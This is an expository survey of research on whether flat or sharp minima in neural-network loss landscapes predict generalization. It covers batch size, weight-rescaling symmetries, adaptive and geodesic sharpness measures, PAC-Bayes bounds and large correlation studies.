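For a 44-layer network on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. The higher learning rate raised large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, the change to batch normalisation then raised it to 90.50%, and the extra updates raised it to 93.07%. With all three changes, large batches matched or beat small batches on five of six networks and fell short by 0.13 percentage points on the sixth. Three of the six network designs came from the 2016 experiments.

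The learning rate partly explains why longer training helped, even though Keskar and colleagues had already trained until the loss stopped improving. Hoffer and colleagues kept the rate high after accuracy on held-out data had stopped changing, and found that this extra training led to a larger improvement once they lowered the rate.

Large batches therefore do not harm generalization in themselves. These experiments do not show whether sharpness does, because Hoffer and colleagues do not report the sharpness of their networks. The extra updates may have moved the weights to flatter regions. Their informal argument supposes this, since the weights must travel at least the width of a minimum to reach it. But the updates may also have improved accuracy in a way unrelated to curvature.

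An appendix to the 2016 paper gives better evidence on this point. When Keskar and colleagues enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and mirrored images, the large-batch networks came within about 1.5 percentage points of the small-batch networks' accuracy and exceeded it in two of four cases. Their sharpness fell to between 104 and 469, still far above the 9 to 30 of the original small-batch networks. Keskar and colleagues also tried a method that makes fuller use of each batch while discouraging large changes to the weights. On the speech data, it raised large-batch accuracy from 59.45% to 61.94%, but sharpness also rose, from 311 to 928.

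So sharpness and accuracy can improve separately, and in this one case one improved while the other worsened. The evidence still supports a correlation between them under a particular training recipe, and later studies tested that correlation on far larger collections of networks. The other half of the proposal, that noisier gradients lead to flatter regions, does not depend on any link between flatness and accuracy.

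### Batch size in language-model pre-training

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied that half of the question in language models with 93 and 170 million weights, based on LLaMA-2 and trained on educational web text. They tracked the top Hessian eigenvalues early in training and plotted the loss along the same random direction at every checkpoint. They describe two phases.

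In the first phase, sharpness is very low at the random starting point, jumps after the first update and then falls steeply as the model moves into flatter regions. Most training runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs gradually to its peak. When Zhou and colleagues cut the warmup to 16 steps, the loss spiked or stalled near the end of warmup, and higher learning rates gave higher spikes. They attribute this to the learning rate growing too fast for the curvature, which limits how large a stable step can be. Over most of the range they tested, a higher peak learning rate needed a proportionally longer warmup.

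In the second phase, batch size matters. Each run trained the larger model for 20,480 steps at the same peak learning rate, with batches of between 0.49 and 7.8 million tokens. Small batches ended in wider basins, and large batches ended in deeper ones, with lower loss on held-out text. Because every run had the same number of updates, the 2017 objection about update counts does not explain the difference in width. The difference in depth is harder to interpret because the runs with the largest batches processed about 160 billion tokens and those with the smallest about 10 billion. Small batches reduced the loss faster per token.

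This reverses the 2016 ranking, in which flatter networks did better on new data. The small classifiers had fitted their training data almost perfectly, so they differed in how well they generalized. In pre-training, the loss is still falling, so reaching a lower loss helps more than finding a flatter minimum.

To explain the trade-off, Zhou and colleagues treat training as a random walk that has run long enough to forget where it started. The probability of finding the model in basin i is then

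P(i) ∝ exp(−L_i/τ) / √(det H_i)

where L_i is the loss at the bottom of the basin, det H_i is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues there, and the noise level τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Take a deep basin whose loss is 0.01 lower than that of a wide one, but whose curvature is four times as high in ten directions. With τ = 0.01, the model is in the deep basin 0.3% of the time. If the batch becomes ten times as large, τ drops to 0.001 and the figure rises to 96%.

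The curvature penalty, half the logarithm of det H_i, is the same sum of log-curvatures used in the 1990s to count the bits needed to specify the weights. The plots do not measure this quantity, because the width of the loss along a random direction depends mainly on the average eigenvalue, while in det H_i a nearly flat direction counts as much as a steep one. Differences in the overall size of the weights can also change the apparent width, an objection that applies to most early measures of sharpness.

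Another experiment also suggests that the ratio of learning rate to batch size matters. After 10 billion tokens, Zhou and colleagues divided the learning rate by 16, multiplied the batch size by 16, or divided the learning rate by four and multiplied the batch size by four. Each change cut the ratio by a factor of 16, and the three loss curves were nearly identical. Dividing only the learning rate by four gave a different curve. They also found that starting with small batches and enlarging them late took about a quarter as many tokens as using the largest batches throughout, and reached nearly the same loss.

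These loss curves could also come from a model that stayed in the same basin, because less noise would lower the loss within a single valley, as in the river-valley picture of learning-rate decay. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes an infinitely small learning rate and does not fully explain why runs that enlarged the batch at different times ended up on the same loss curve.

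### When noise leads to sharper solutions

The random-walk theory assumes that gradient noise has the same strength in every basin. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and reach a different conclusion about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of following gradients computed on random batches. Their model is a network with several layers but no nonlinear functions between them, so its output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. The target outputs come from a linear rule plus random noise. Many settings of the weights fit equally well, because enlarging one layer and shrinking the next can leave the output unchanged. These settings range from flat to arbitrarily sharp, as measured by the trace of the Hessian.

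Earlier theory had shown that, at a small learning rate η, SGD behaves as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (η/4) E‖g_batch‖²

where g_batch is the gradient from one batch. At a minimum of L the full gradient is zero, but the batch gradients still fluctuate because the labels are noisy. Among equally good solutions, SGD therefore drifts toward the one where they fluctuate least. That is also the flattest solution if the noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across the outputs, and only then.

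A network with two layers, two inputs and two outputs shows why. Suppose the correct rule copies the inputs, which have unit variance, and the labels have noise of standard deviation 1 on the first output and s on the second. The formula in the paper then gives a trace of

√2 · √(1+s²) · (1 + 1/s) + 2√2 · (1+s) / √(1+s²)

With s = 1 this is 8, the lowest value any solution can have. It rises to 18.7 with s = 0.1 and 146 with s = 0.01. Each last-layer weight passes its output's noise back into the first layer's gradient, so a large weight adds much more noise on a noisy output than on a quiet one. At s = 0.01, SGD therefore converges to a last-layer weight of 8.4 for the quiet output and 0.84 for the noisy one, and the first layer compensates. The trace counts both outputs equally, so the large weight makes the solution sharp.

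When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from small batches to full-batch gradient descent during training, its sharpness stopped rising, which confirmed that the noise caused the drift. Uneven label noise also produced sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including a recurrent network and a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Xu and colleagues suggest that real language models may sharpen for the same reason, since common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they did not test this on text.

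The exact result holds only in the limit of a small learning rate, and it describes only where training ends up. In that limit, batch size affects the speed of the drift but not its endpoint, so the model cannot reproduce the dependence on batch size that Zhou and colleagues observed. The model still rules out any general law that gradient noise favours flat minima, because its outcome depends on how the noise is distributed across the outputs.

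## Rescaling a network's weights to change its sharpness

Enlarging one layer and shrinking the next can make a linear network arbitrarily sharp without changing its output, and the same rescaling works in many nonlinear networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used it to argue that flatness, as researchers then defined it, cannot explain why a network performs well on new data.

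Their main argument concerns networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive constant α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all of one layer's weights and biases by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α leaves the network's predictions unchanged on every possible input. Its accuracy on new data is therefore unchanged too.

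### A network with two weights

The smallest example has one weight after another and a single training example, with input 1 and target 1. With squared error, the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Any two weights whose product is 1 minimize the loss, and all such pairs compute the same function. At each minimum, the Hessian has diagonal entries w₂² and w₁² and off-diagonal entries equal to 1, so its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction in which one weight grows while the other shrinks.

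| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 0.01 on each weight | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Average rise in loss, noise of 1% of each weight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

At (10, 0.1), nearly all the error in the output comes from noise on the small weight. Adding 0.01 to that weight raises the output from 1 to 1.1, whereas adding 0.01 to either weight at (1, 1) raises it only to 1.01. Relative noise changes the output to (1 + a)(1 + b), where a and b are the relative errors in the two weights. This expression does not contain the weights, so the two networks respond identically to relative noise of any size.

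### Which measures rescaling affects

In a larger network, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature along the second layer's weights by α². Dinh and colleagues show that this can push the top eigenvalue and the trace above any chosen value, at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. Counting the sharp directions is also unreliable, because rescaling can change the count. In a deeper network, we can enlarge the layer with the fewest weights and shrink all the others. The number of nonzero eigenvalues that stay below the chosen value is then at most the number of weights in the enlarged layer.

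The worst-case measure from the large-batch experiments of 2016 has the same weakness, even though it lets each weight move by up to 0.001 times its size plus 0.001, so larger weights can move further. At (1, 1), these changes can raise the loss by only about 0.000008. At (1000, 0.001), the small weight can reach zero, and the loss can rise to about 0.5, the same as if the network ignored its input. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for the version of the measure that searches only random directions, at least for ordinary ReLU weights.

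The 1990s definition of a flat minimum, a large connected region of nearly constant error, fails for a different reason, which is that the region can be infinitely large. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The strip narrows as w₁ grows, but the stretch from w₁ = 10 to 100 has the same area as the stretch from 1 to 10, so the total area is infinite. The region is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless one of the layers is entirely zero, so the definition makes all these minima equally flat.

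Dinh and colleagues also consider a change of coordinates. Suppose a loss has two equally curved minima, at w = 1 and w = 10, and we replace w with v = log w. At each minimum, the curvature with respect to v is w² times the curvature with respect to w, so the second minimum becomes a hundred times as sharp as the first. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) replies that such discrepancies arise only when people don't convert distances along with the coordinates. Near w = 10, a change of 0.01 in v is a change of about 0.1 in w, and a measure that accounts for this gives the same sharpness in both coordinates. This does not solve the rescaling problem, however, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are different points in the same coordinates.

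### What the objection leaves standing

If networks with identical predictions can have arbitrarily different curvature, raw curvature cannot by itself explain generalization. Curvature could still correlate with generalization among the networks that training produces, since training does not rescale layers arbitrarily. In the two-weight example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w₁² − w₂² constant, so weights that start similar in size remain so. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among trained networks, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. But anyone who reports such a correlation has to show that it is not a by-product of differences in weight size.

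The rescaled network really is more fragile. If a device adds an error of about 0.01 to every stored weight, the network at (10, 0.1) suffers 50 times as much damage as the one at (1, 1), although they were equally accurate beforehand. Raw curvature also affects training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the ordinary Hessian, not a measure corrected for rescaling, governs how stochastic gradient descent moves. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step multiplies a small error in the sharp direction by 0.8 at (1, 1), so the weights converge, and by −9 at (10, 0.1), so they diverge.

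### Filter-normalized plots

Differences in weight size can make sharpness comparisons misleading even when nobody has rescaled a network on purpose. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), Li, Xu and colleagues trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 and 8,192 images and plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one sharp, as in the 2016 experiments. With weight decay, the large-batch solution looked wider, yet the small-batch network still did better on new data.

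The sizes of the weights explain the flip. Small batches mean more updates per epoch, so weight decay shrinks the weights more often. The large-batch network had smaller weights without weight decay, while the small-batch network had smaller weights with it. In both cases the network with smaller weights looked sharper. The difference in size did not affect the predictions, because the classifier used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output.

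Li and colleagues therefore match the size of a random direction d to the size of the weights, one filter at a time. A filter is the set of weights that produces the output of one neuron, or of one channel in an image network. For each filter f, they replace d_f with

(‖θ_f‖ / ‖d_f‖) d_f

With this correction the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper and had higher test error. The difference was much subtler than in the uncorrected plots.

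Filter normalization cancels the rescaling of whole layers and the differences in filter size that batch normalization makes irrelevant, but it does not fully cancel the rescaling of a single neuron. Suppose two neurons feed one output, each through a weight of 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes the output's filter from (1, 1) to (0.1, 1). The filter's length falls only from 1.41 to 1.005, and the noise on it falls in proportion. The first neuron's outgoing weight now receives about seven times as much noise relative to its size as before.

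Normalizing the directions also has a practical limit. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that in some networks the layer outputs explode along normalized directions, because limiting the change in the weights does not limit the change in the signals.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, apply the idea of relative noise to worst-case sensitivity. Their adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all weight changes δ that satisfy

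√( Σ_i (δ_i / |θ_i|)² ) ≤ ρ

In the two-weight example with ρ = 0.01, adaptive sharpness is about 0.0001 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). It is invariant because a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged also turns any permitted weight change into a permitted change of the rescaled network, with the same loss. This holds for rescaling single neurons as well as layers. Kwon and colleagues also found that adaptive sharpness tracked generalization more closely than ordinary sharpness did, though later tests were less favourable.

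Kwon and colleagues also offer a filter-wise version, which scales δ by the length of each filter, and state that it has the same invariance. The example with two neurons shows that it lacks this invariance when a neuron feeds into another filter. Kwon and colleagues reject scaling by layer because it fails their condition for invariance, and scaling by filter fails the same condition in this example. The earlier *Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) handles rescaling by normalizing each neuron, but according to Kwon and colleagues it requires the gradient to be zero.

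Element-wise scaling creates a new problem when a symmetry adds to the weights instead of multiplying them. If a classifier's output biases are all about 0.1, adding 100 to each changes neither the probabilities nor the effect of absolute noise. But relative noise of 1% now shifts each logit by about 1, up from about 0.001. Kwon and colleagues note that the remedy is to perturb biases on a fixed scale, regardless of their size.

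Adding the same vector to every row of the matrix that produces the logits also leaves the probabilities unchanged. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) proves that a flatness estimate based on the raw matrix can grow without limit under such shifts. The paper solves this by taking the smallest value of the estimate over all possible shifts. Fixing the biases does not solve the problem for adaptive sharpness, because the shift also changes the sizes of the weights.

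### Symmetries of attention

Many transformers use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and scaling a GeLU's input does not scale its output by the same factor. The original argument therefore does not carry over exactly to those layers. Attention layers, on the other hand, have a much richer set of symmetries. An attention head decides how much each token should draw on the others by comparing vectors called queries and keys. The matrices Q and K that produce them affect the result only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A,

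(QA⁻¹)(KAᵀ)ᵀ = QKᵀ

so replacing Q with QA⁻¹ and K with KAᵀ changes nothing. The matrices that produce the head's values and its output form another such pair.

Adaptive sharpness is guaranteed to stay the same only if A stretches or reorders the columns without mixing them. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), and the loss is half the squared difference between their dot product and 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns each into (0.71, 0.71) and leaves their dot product unchanged. Absolute noise of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0001 on average, both before and after the rotation. Relative noise of 1% raises it by 0.0001 before the rotation but by only 0.00005 after. Relative noise therefore removes the dependence on rescaling but introduces a dependence on rotation, which absolute noise does not have.

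Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, propose a measure that removes the whole family. They treat all weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point, and consider only movements from one such point to another. In one version of their measure, a change (δ_Q, δ_K) has squared length

Tr[ (QᵀQ)⁻¹ δ_Qᵀδ_Q + (KᵀK)⁻¹ δ_Kᵀδ_K ]

which is the same for every choice of A. The weights then move along a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line in a curved space, and geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss that a geodesic of limited length can reach. For attention the calculation approximates the geodesic to second order.

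In the two-weight example, the worst geodesic multiplies both weights by the same growing factor. The resulting sharpness is almost the same as adaptive sharpness at ρ = 0.01, but at ρ = 1 it is 4.85, compared with 1.83 for adaptive sharpness. The bending of the path therefore matters only for large perturbations.

Da Silva and colleagues then compared each measure with the generalization gap, the difference between test and training error. They used 50 simple networks trained on artificial data, 72 versions of the image model CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, and 35 versions of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two models always has the larger gap and −1 if it always has the smaller.

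| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, length as above | Geodesic sharpness, alternative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| CLIP on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| BERT on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Accounting for the symmetries strengthened the correlation every time, but on ImageNet the sharper models generalized better. The correlation there was −0.71, which means that in about 85% of pairs the sharper model had the smaller generalization gap. On MNLI the correlation had the expected sign but was much weaker (with 35 models, chance alone produces values of about ±0.12). Weight scaling was evidently hiding a relation between sharpness and generalization, but that relation is not consistent across datasets. Da Silva and colleagues say the measure is of limited use for prediction until someone explains why the sign changes.

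Geodesic sharpness also leaves some symmetries in place. Outside attention, it uses the element-wise rule, so it has the same problem with shifts in the output matrix. In transformers that normalize signals just before attention, enlarging one component of the normalization's gain can be offset by shrinking the matching rows of the query, key and value matrices, and the length formula does not cancel this rescaling. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes the space that remains after removing every symmetry within the heads, but it analyzes the geometry and does not test sharpness.

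*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) also describes another symmetry, reordering neurons. This only reorders the rows and columns of the Hessian, so the eigenvalues and the noise sensitivity stay the same, but it can change the measured distance between two networks.

### Comparing the noise sensitivity of two models

The right noise depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who wants to know which model will better tolerate a particular kind of error should add that kind of error, at the scale it will have in practice. If the errors have a fixed absolute size, correcting for weight size would hide the fragility the engineer needs to find.

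A researcher who wants to connect sensitivity with generalization needs a measure that gives the same value for any weights that compute the same function. No measure in common use fully meets this standard. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore treats invariance to rescaling as desirable but does not require it of the measures it includes, since rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. A study should at least state which of these changes do not affect its measure. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that researchers now regard this information as part of what a measure means.

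It also helps to report the size of the weights in each layer and to run the test with both absolute and relative noise. If the models rank differently under the two kinds of noise, a difference in weight size is the first explanation to check. Matching rankings are reassuring but not conclusive, as the example of the rotated query and key shows.

A more direct check is to change one model's weights without changing its outputs. In a ReLU network, the experimenter can multiply one layer by 10 and divide the next by 10. In a transformer, they can insert a random invertible matrix and its inverse between the queries and keys. After confirming that the outputs are unchanged, the experimenter repeats the noise test. If the result changes by as much as the original gap between the two models, that gap may reflect only how each model's weights represent its function.

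## Tests of whether flatness predicts accuracy on new data

If a network keeps its accuracy when random noise shifts its weights, a theorem called the PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bound limits its error on new data. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show that flat networks do better than sharp ones. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing large collections of trained networks.

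### The PAC-Bayes bound

Let err(θ) be the share of new examples that a network with weights θ gets wrong, and êrr(θ) the share of its N training examples that it gets wrong. Choose a starting point θ₀ and a noise scale σ before seeing the data. In the form given by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, the bound is

E[err(θ+δ)] ≤ E[êrr(θ+δ)] + √( (K + ln(N/β)) / (2(N−1)) )

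with K = ‖θ−θ₀‖² / (2σ²)

Both averages are over normal noise δ of scale σ. K is the KL divergence between two normal distributions of weights with scale σ, one centered on the trained weights and the other on the starting weights. It is large when training has moved the weights far compared with the noise they tolerate. The bound fails with probability at most β, because the training set may be unrepresentative. Otherwise it holds for every θ at once, including weights fitted to that set.

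With 50,000 training examples, weights at distance 10 from their starting values, and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), a network that tolerates noise of 0.1 has K = 10²/(2 × 0.1²) = 5,000, and ln(N/β) adds only 14. The square root is then 0.22, so the error rate on new data is at most 22 percentage points above the error rate on the training data, with both measured under noise. If the network tolerates noise of only 0.05, K is 20,000 and the gap can be as large as 45 percentage points. Below a noise scale of about 0.022, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points and gives no information.

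K is also a description length. A K of 5,000 is about 7,200 bits, so the bound is a precise version of the 1990s argument that flat minima take fewer bits to specify. The number of weights does not appear directly in the bound, but it affects how much noise a network can tolerate. Noise of 0.1 on each of a million weights has a length of about 100, ten times the distance the weights moved in this example. Under the second-order formula, this noise raises the loss by less than 0.1 only if the trace of the Hessian is below 20.

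Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained informative upper limits on the error rates of real networks. They trained fully connected networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 MNIST images. They then searched for the noise that gave the lowest limit, adjusting both its centre and a separate scale for each weight. A tighter version of the formula gave limits between 16.1% and 22.3%, while the noisy networks' actual error rate was about 3.4%.

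These limits apply to a network that draws new noise for every prediction, not to the trained network itself, whose error rate was below 2%. The limits did distinguish learning from memorising. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, K rose from about 5,000 to 201,000 and the limit exceeded 100%, as it should for a network that does no better than chance on new images.

A poor guarantee is not evidence of poor accuracy, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make its PAC-Bayes bound useless without changing its predictions. Experiments are needed to test whether flatness correlates with accuracy on new data, whether it causes higher accuracy, and whether it helps engineers choose between models. A correlation would not establish a cause, and it could be too weak or too dependent on the training recipe to guide the choice of model.

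### Thousands of small image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues made the first large comparison. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of seven settings with three options each: batch size, learning rate, optimiser, weight decay, depth, width and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise a measure could succeed just by reflecting how well each network fitted the training data. Repeated runs and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

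They ranked the networks by more than 40 measures and compared each ranking with the generalization gap in error rate. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, first over all pairs of networks and then averaged over groups in which only one setting varied.

| Measure | All networks | One setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Random-noise sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.365 | 0.315 |
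| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Variation between examples' gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound based on how strongly each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best sharpness measure was based on the largest relative weight change that kept the training error below 10% even in the worst direction found. A smaller change meant a sharper network. The measure's correlation of 0.484 means that it put 74% of pairs in the right order. It did better than the random-noise version, although the PAC-Bayes bound concerns random noise.

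The second column helps reveal when a measure scores well mainly because it tracks depth. Depth strongly affected generalization in these networks, so a measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36 over all networks, but only 0.11 when averaged over the seven settings.

An average can still hide failures in particular settings. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, criticised the method for this and argued for judging a measure by how reliably it performs across different settings. In the original results, the best sharpness measure had a correlation of 0.82 when only depth varied, but 0.15 when only dropout did. The PAC-Bayes bound had a slightly negative correlation when only dropout or only width varied.

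### Transformers and fine-tuned models

The early studies used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers and larger data sets in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They mainly used a version of adaptive sharpness that limits each weight's relative change separately.

Andriushchenko and colleagues computed sharpness both with the raw logits and with logits divided by their spread, because the scale of the output weights also affects sharpness. Once a classifier gets its training examples right, enlarging those weights makes it more confident, which lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing any answer. For example, if one output weight puts the right class 5 logits ahead of its only rival, doubling that weight raises the lead to 10 and cuts the curvature, measured relative to the size of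 the weight, by a factor of 37.

They found little support for flatness in three collections of models:

- **Vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** Error rates in the 56 models ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With standardised logits, sharpness mostly separated models trained with dropout and a similar technique from the rest, and this did not match the ranking by error. With raw logits, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.
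- **Versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet.** Sharpness did not identify the best of 72 models on ordinary test images. On drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs, the sharper models did better.
- **Versions of BERT fine-tuned on the sentence-pair test MNLI.** The 50 models differed only in their random seeds. On one set of trick questions their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, yet no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

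One possible explanation is that these models were not close to a minimum, so the slope of the loss may have dominated the measure. To check, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images), flatter ones did better on new data. When they pooled the groups, the correlation fell to 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. Augmentation improved accuracy in a way sharpness did not capture. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and the correlation was −0.68 with raw logits.

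The correlation between flatness and accuracy on new data holds for some families of networks but not in general. A simple model shows why no single measure of sharpness could work for every network. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. With a suitable relative scaling, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest of those absolute values.

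Suppose the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) fit the training data equally well. Average-case sharpness is 1 for the first solution and 2 for the second, whereas worst-case sharpness is 1 and 0.5, so the first is flatter by the average-case measure and the second by the worst-case measure. The first solution is the right one if only a few inputs matter, and the second is if all of them matter equally, so choosing the right measure requires knowing something about the data that cannot be learned from the curvature.

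### Newer measures and larger noise

Two more recent studies report much stronger relations. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces a measure based on Rényi entropy, which describes how evenly a distribution is spread and has an adjustable parameter. Across several tasks, including CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the new measure correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than any other measure compared. But the plotted results use the parameter value that gave the highest correlation. This favours the new measure, because someone predicting the gap for unfamiliar networks would have to fix the parameter in advance.

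*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* combines sharpness with network complexity. If one network is both flatter and simpler than another, it should have the smaller generalization gap. The study counts how often this prediction fails among the pairs of networks to which it applies. Measures unrelated to the gap would fail about half the time.

The size of the noise made a large difference. For an 18-layer network without batch normalisation, with the length of the weight vector as the measure of complexity, the prediction failed in 49.5% of pairs when sharpness was measured by the Hessian trace. It failed in 3.4% when sharpness was measured using random noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's size. For a 13-layer network, the failure rate fell from 61.0% to 3.0%. Using the top eigenvalue instead of the trace changed the failure rate much less.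 Curvature exactly at the trained weights may therefore be the wrong thing to measure, since noise this large moves the weights into a region where the second-order formula no longer applies.

The choice of complexity measure also mattered. In a pool of networks with different designs, the length of the weight vector became unreliable, failing in about 30% of pairs even with large noise. Using the overall size of the logits instead cut failures to 2.1%. The size of the noise then hardly mattered in most settings, and the plain Hessian trace failed in 4.1% of pairs in the same pool.

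This success is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems, because the study defines the gap as the difference in loss, not in error rate. If a wrong answer's logit exceeds the right answer's by 5, the loss on that example is about 5, and if it exceeds it by 10, the loss is about 10. A network with larger logits therefore tends to have a larger gap even if it makes the same mistakes. Logit size may partly be a measure of overconfidence. The relation also did not hold for a wide network without batch normalisation, where even the best combinations failed in more than a quarter of pairs.

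Differences in noise size probably do not fully explain the conflict with the 2023 results, because Andriushchenko and colleagues reached similar conclusions with several sizes and with both average-case and worst-case sharpness. But they tested sharpness on its own and mostly compared it with the error rate, so the two studies did not measure quite the same relationship.

### Whether flatness is a cause

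A training setting can affect both sharpness and accuracy, so the two can be correlated without any causal link between them. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues measured how much knowing the sharpness reduced uncertainty about which of two networks had the smaller gap, when up to two of the settings were already known. In the least favourable case, their best sharpness measure still removed 5.4% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.01% for a random measure. The correlation was therefore not due to any one or two settings. The test cannot hold all seven settings fixed, since the networks would then no longer differ, and Jiang and colleagues call their method only a small step toward finding causes.

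The learning rate likely affects both flatness and accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that higher learning rates went with lower adaptive sharpness in both convolutional networks and transformers. When a network trains from scratch, a high learning rate often improves accuracy as well, so flatness and accuracy appear together. In fine-tuning, a high rate can erase useful features from the original model. The tuned model is then flatter but less accurate on unfamiliar images, which would explain the reversed correlation for CLIP.

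A more direct test is to change the flatness on purpose. Training methods that seek flat regions, such as sharpness-aware minimization, often raise accuracy, but they may change other properties of the network at the same time. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, examined this in networks with two layers of weights and ReLUs. They identified three situations, depending on the data and the details of the network:

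1. Flatness guarantees good performance on new data.
2. Some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, and training methods that minimise sharpness fail too.
3. Some of the flattest solutions generalize badly, but the same training methods still find ones that generalize well.

In the third situation, methods designed to lower sharpness succeed for some other reason, since the bad solutions are just as flat. An accuracy gain from such a method therefore does not prove that flatness caused it. Similarly, weight decay often improves accuracy, yet the size of the weights was one of the weaker predictors in the comparison of 2,187 networks.

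Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimization often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better accuracy and more reliable confidence. When they tightened the boundary between classes in artificial two-class problems, sharpness could increase even though the network still classified new points perfectly. They interpret this to mean that some functions need a sharp solution, so sharpness partly reflects what the network has to compute and not only how well it has learned.

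Extreme flatness can even stop a network from learning. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, a paper from the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) and the University of British Columbia, used gradient descent with the largest steps that still allowed it to converge. With K classes (K now being a count, not a divergence) and squared error averaged over the outputs, the loss for one example is

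(1/K) Σ_c (f_c − y_c)²

where y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Raising the final layer's bias for class c by some amount raises f_c by the same amount, so the curvature along each of these biases is always 2/K. The top eigenvalue of the Hessian can never be smaller than that. With ten classes, the minimum possible sharpness is 0.2.

Several runs reached a flat minimum within about 100 steps and then stayed at the accuracy of random guessing. In at least one layer, more than 95% of the neurons had outputs close to zero. The gradients for the hidden layers almost vanished, so little besides the final biases kept changing. The minimum was flat because most of the weights had almost no effect on the network's predictions. When Galli and colleagues kept the step size below the number of classes, training passed through slightly sharper regions, and runs that had failed reached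 low loss and better test accuracy.

The stuck networks had high training loss and were at saddle points, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others, so they were not at flat minima in the usual sense. The result rules out low sharpness as a goal in itself, but it does not test whether flatness helps among networks that fit their training data equally well. The main experiments used only 5,000 training images each, and Galli and colleagues want larger experiments to confirm the accuracy results. MCML's *When Flatter Is Not Always Better* (2026) also cautions that the findings do not make flatness unimportant.

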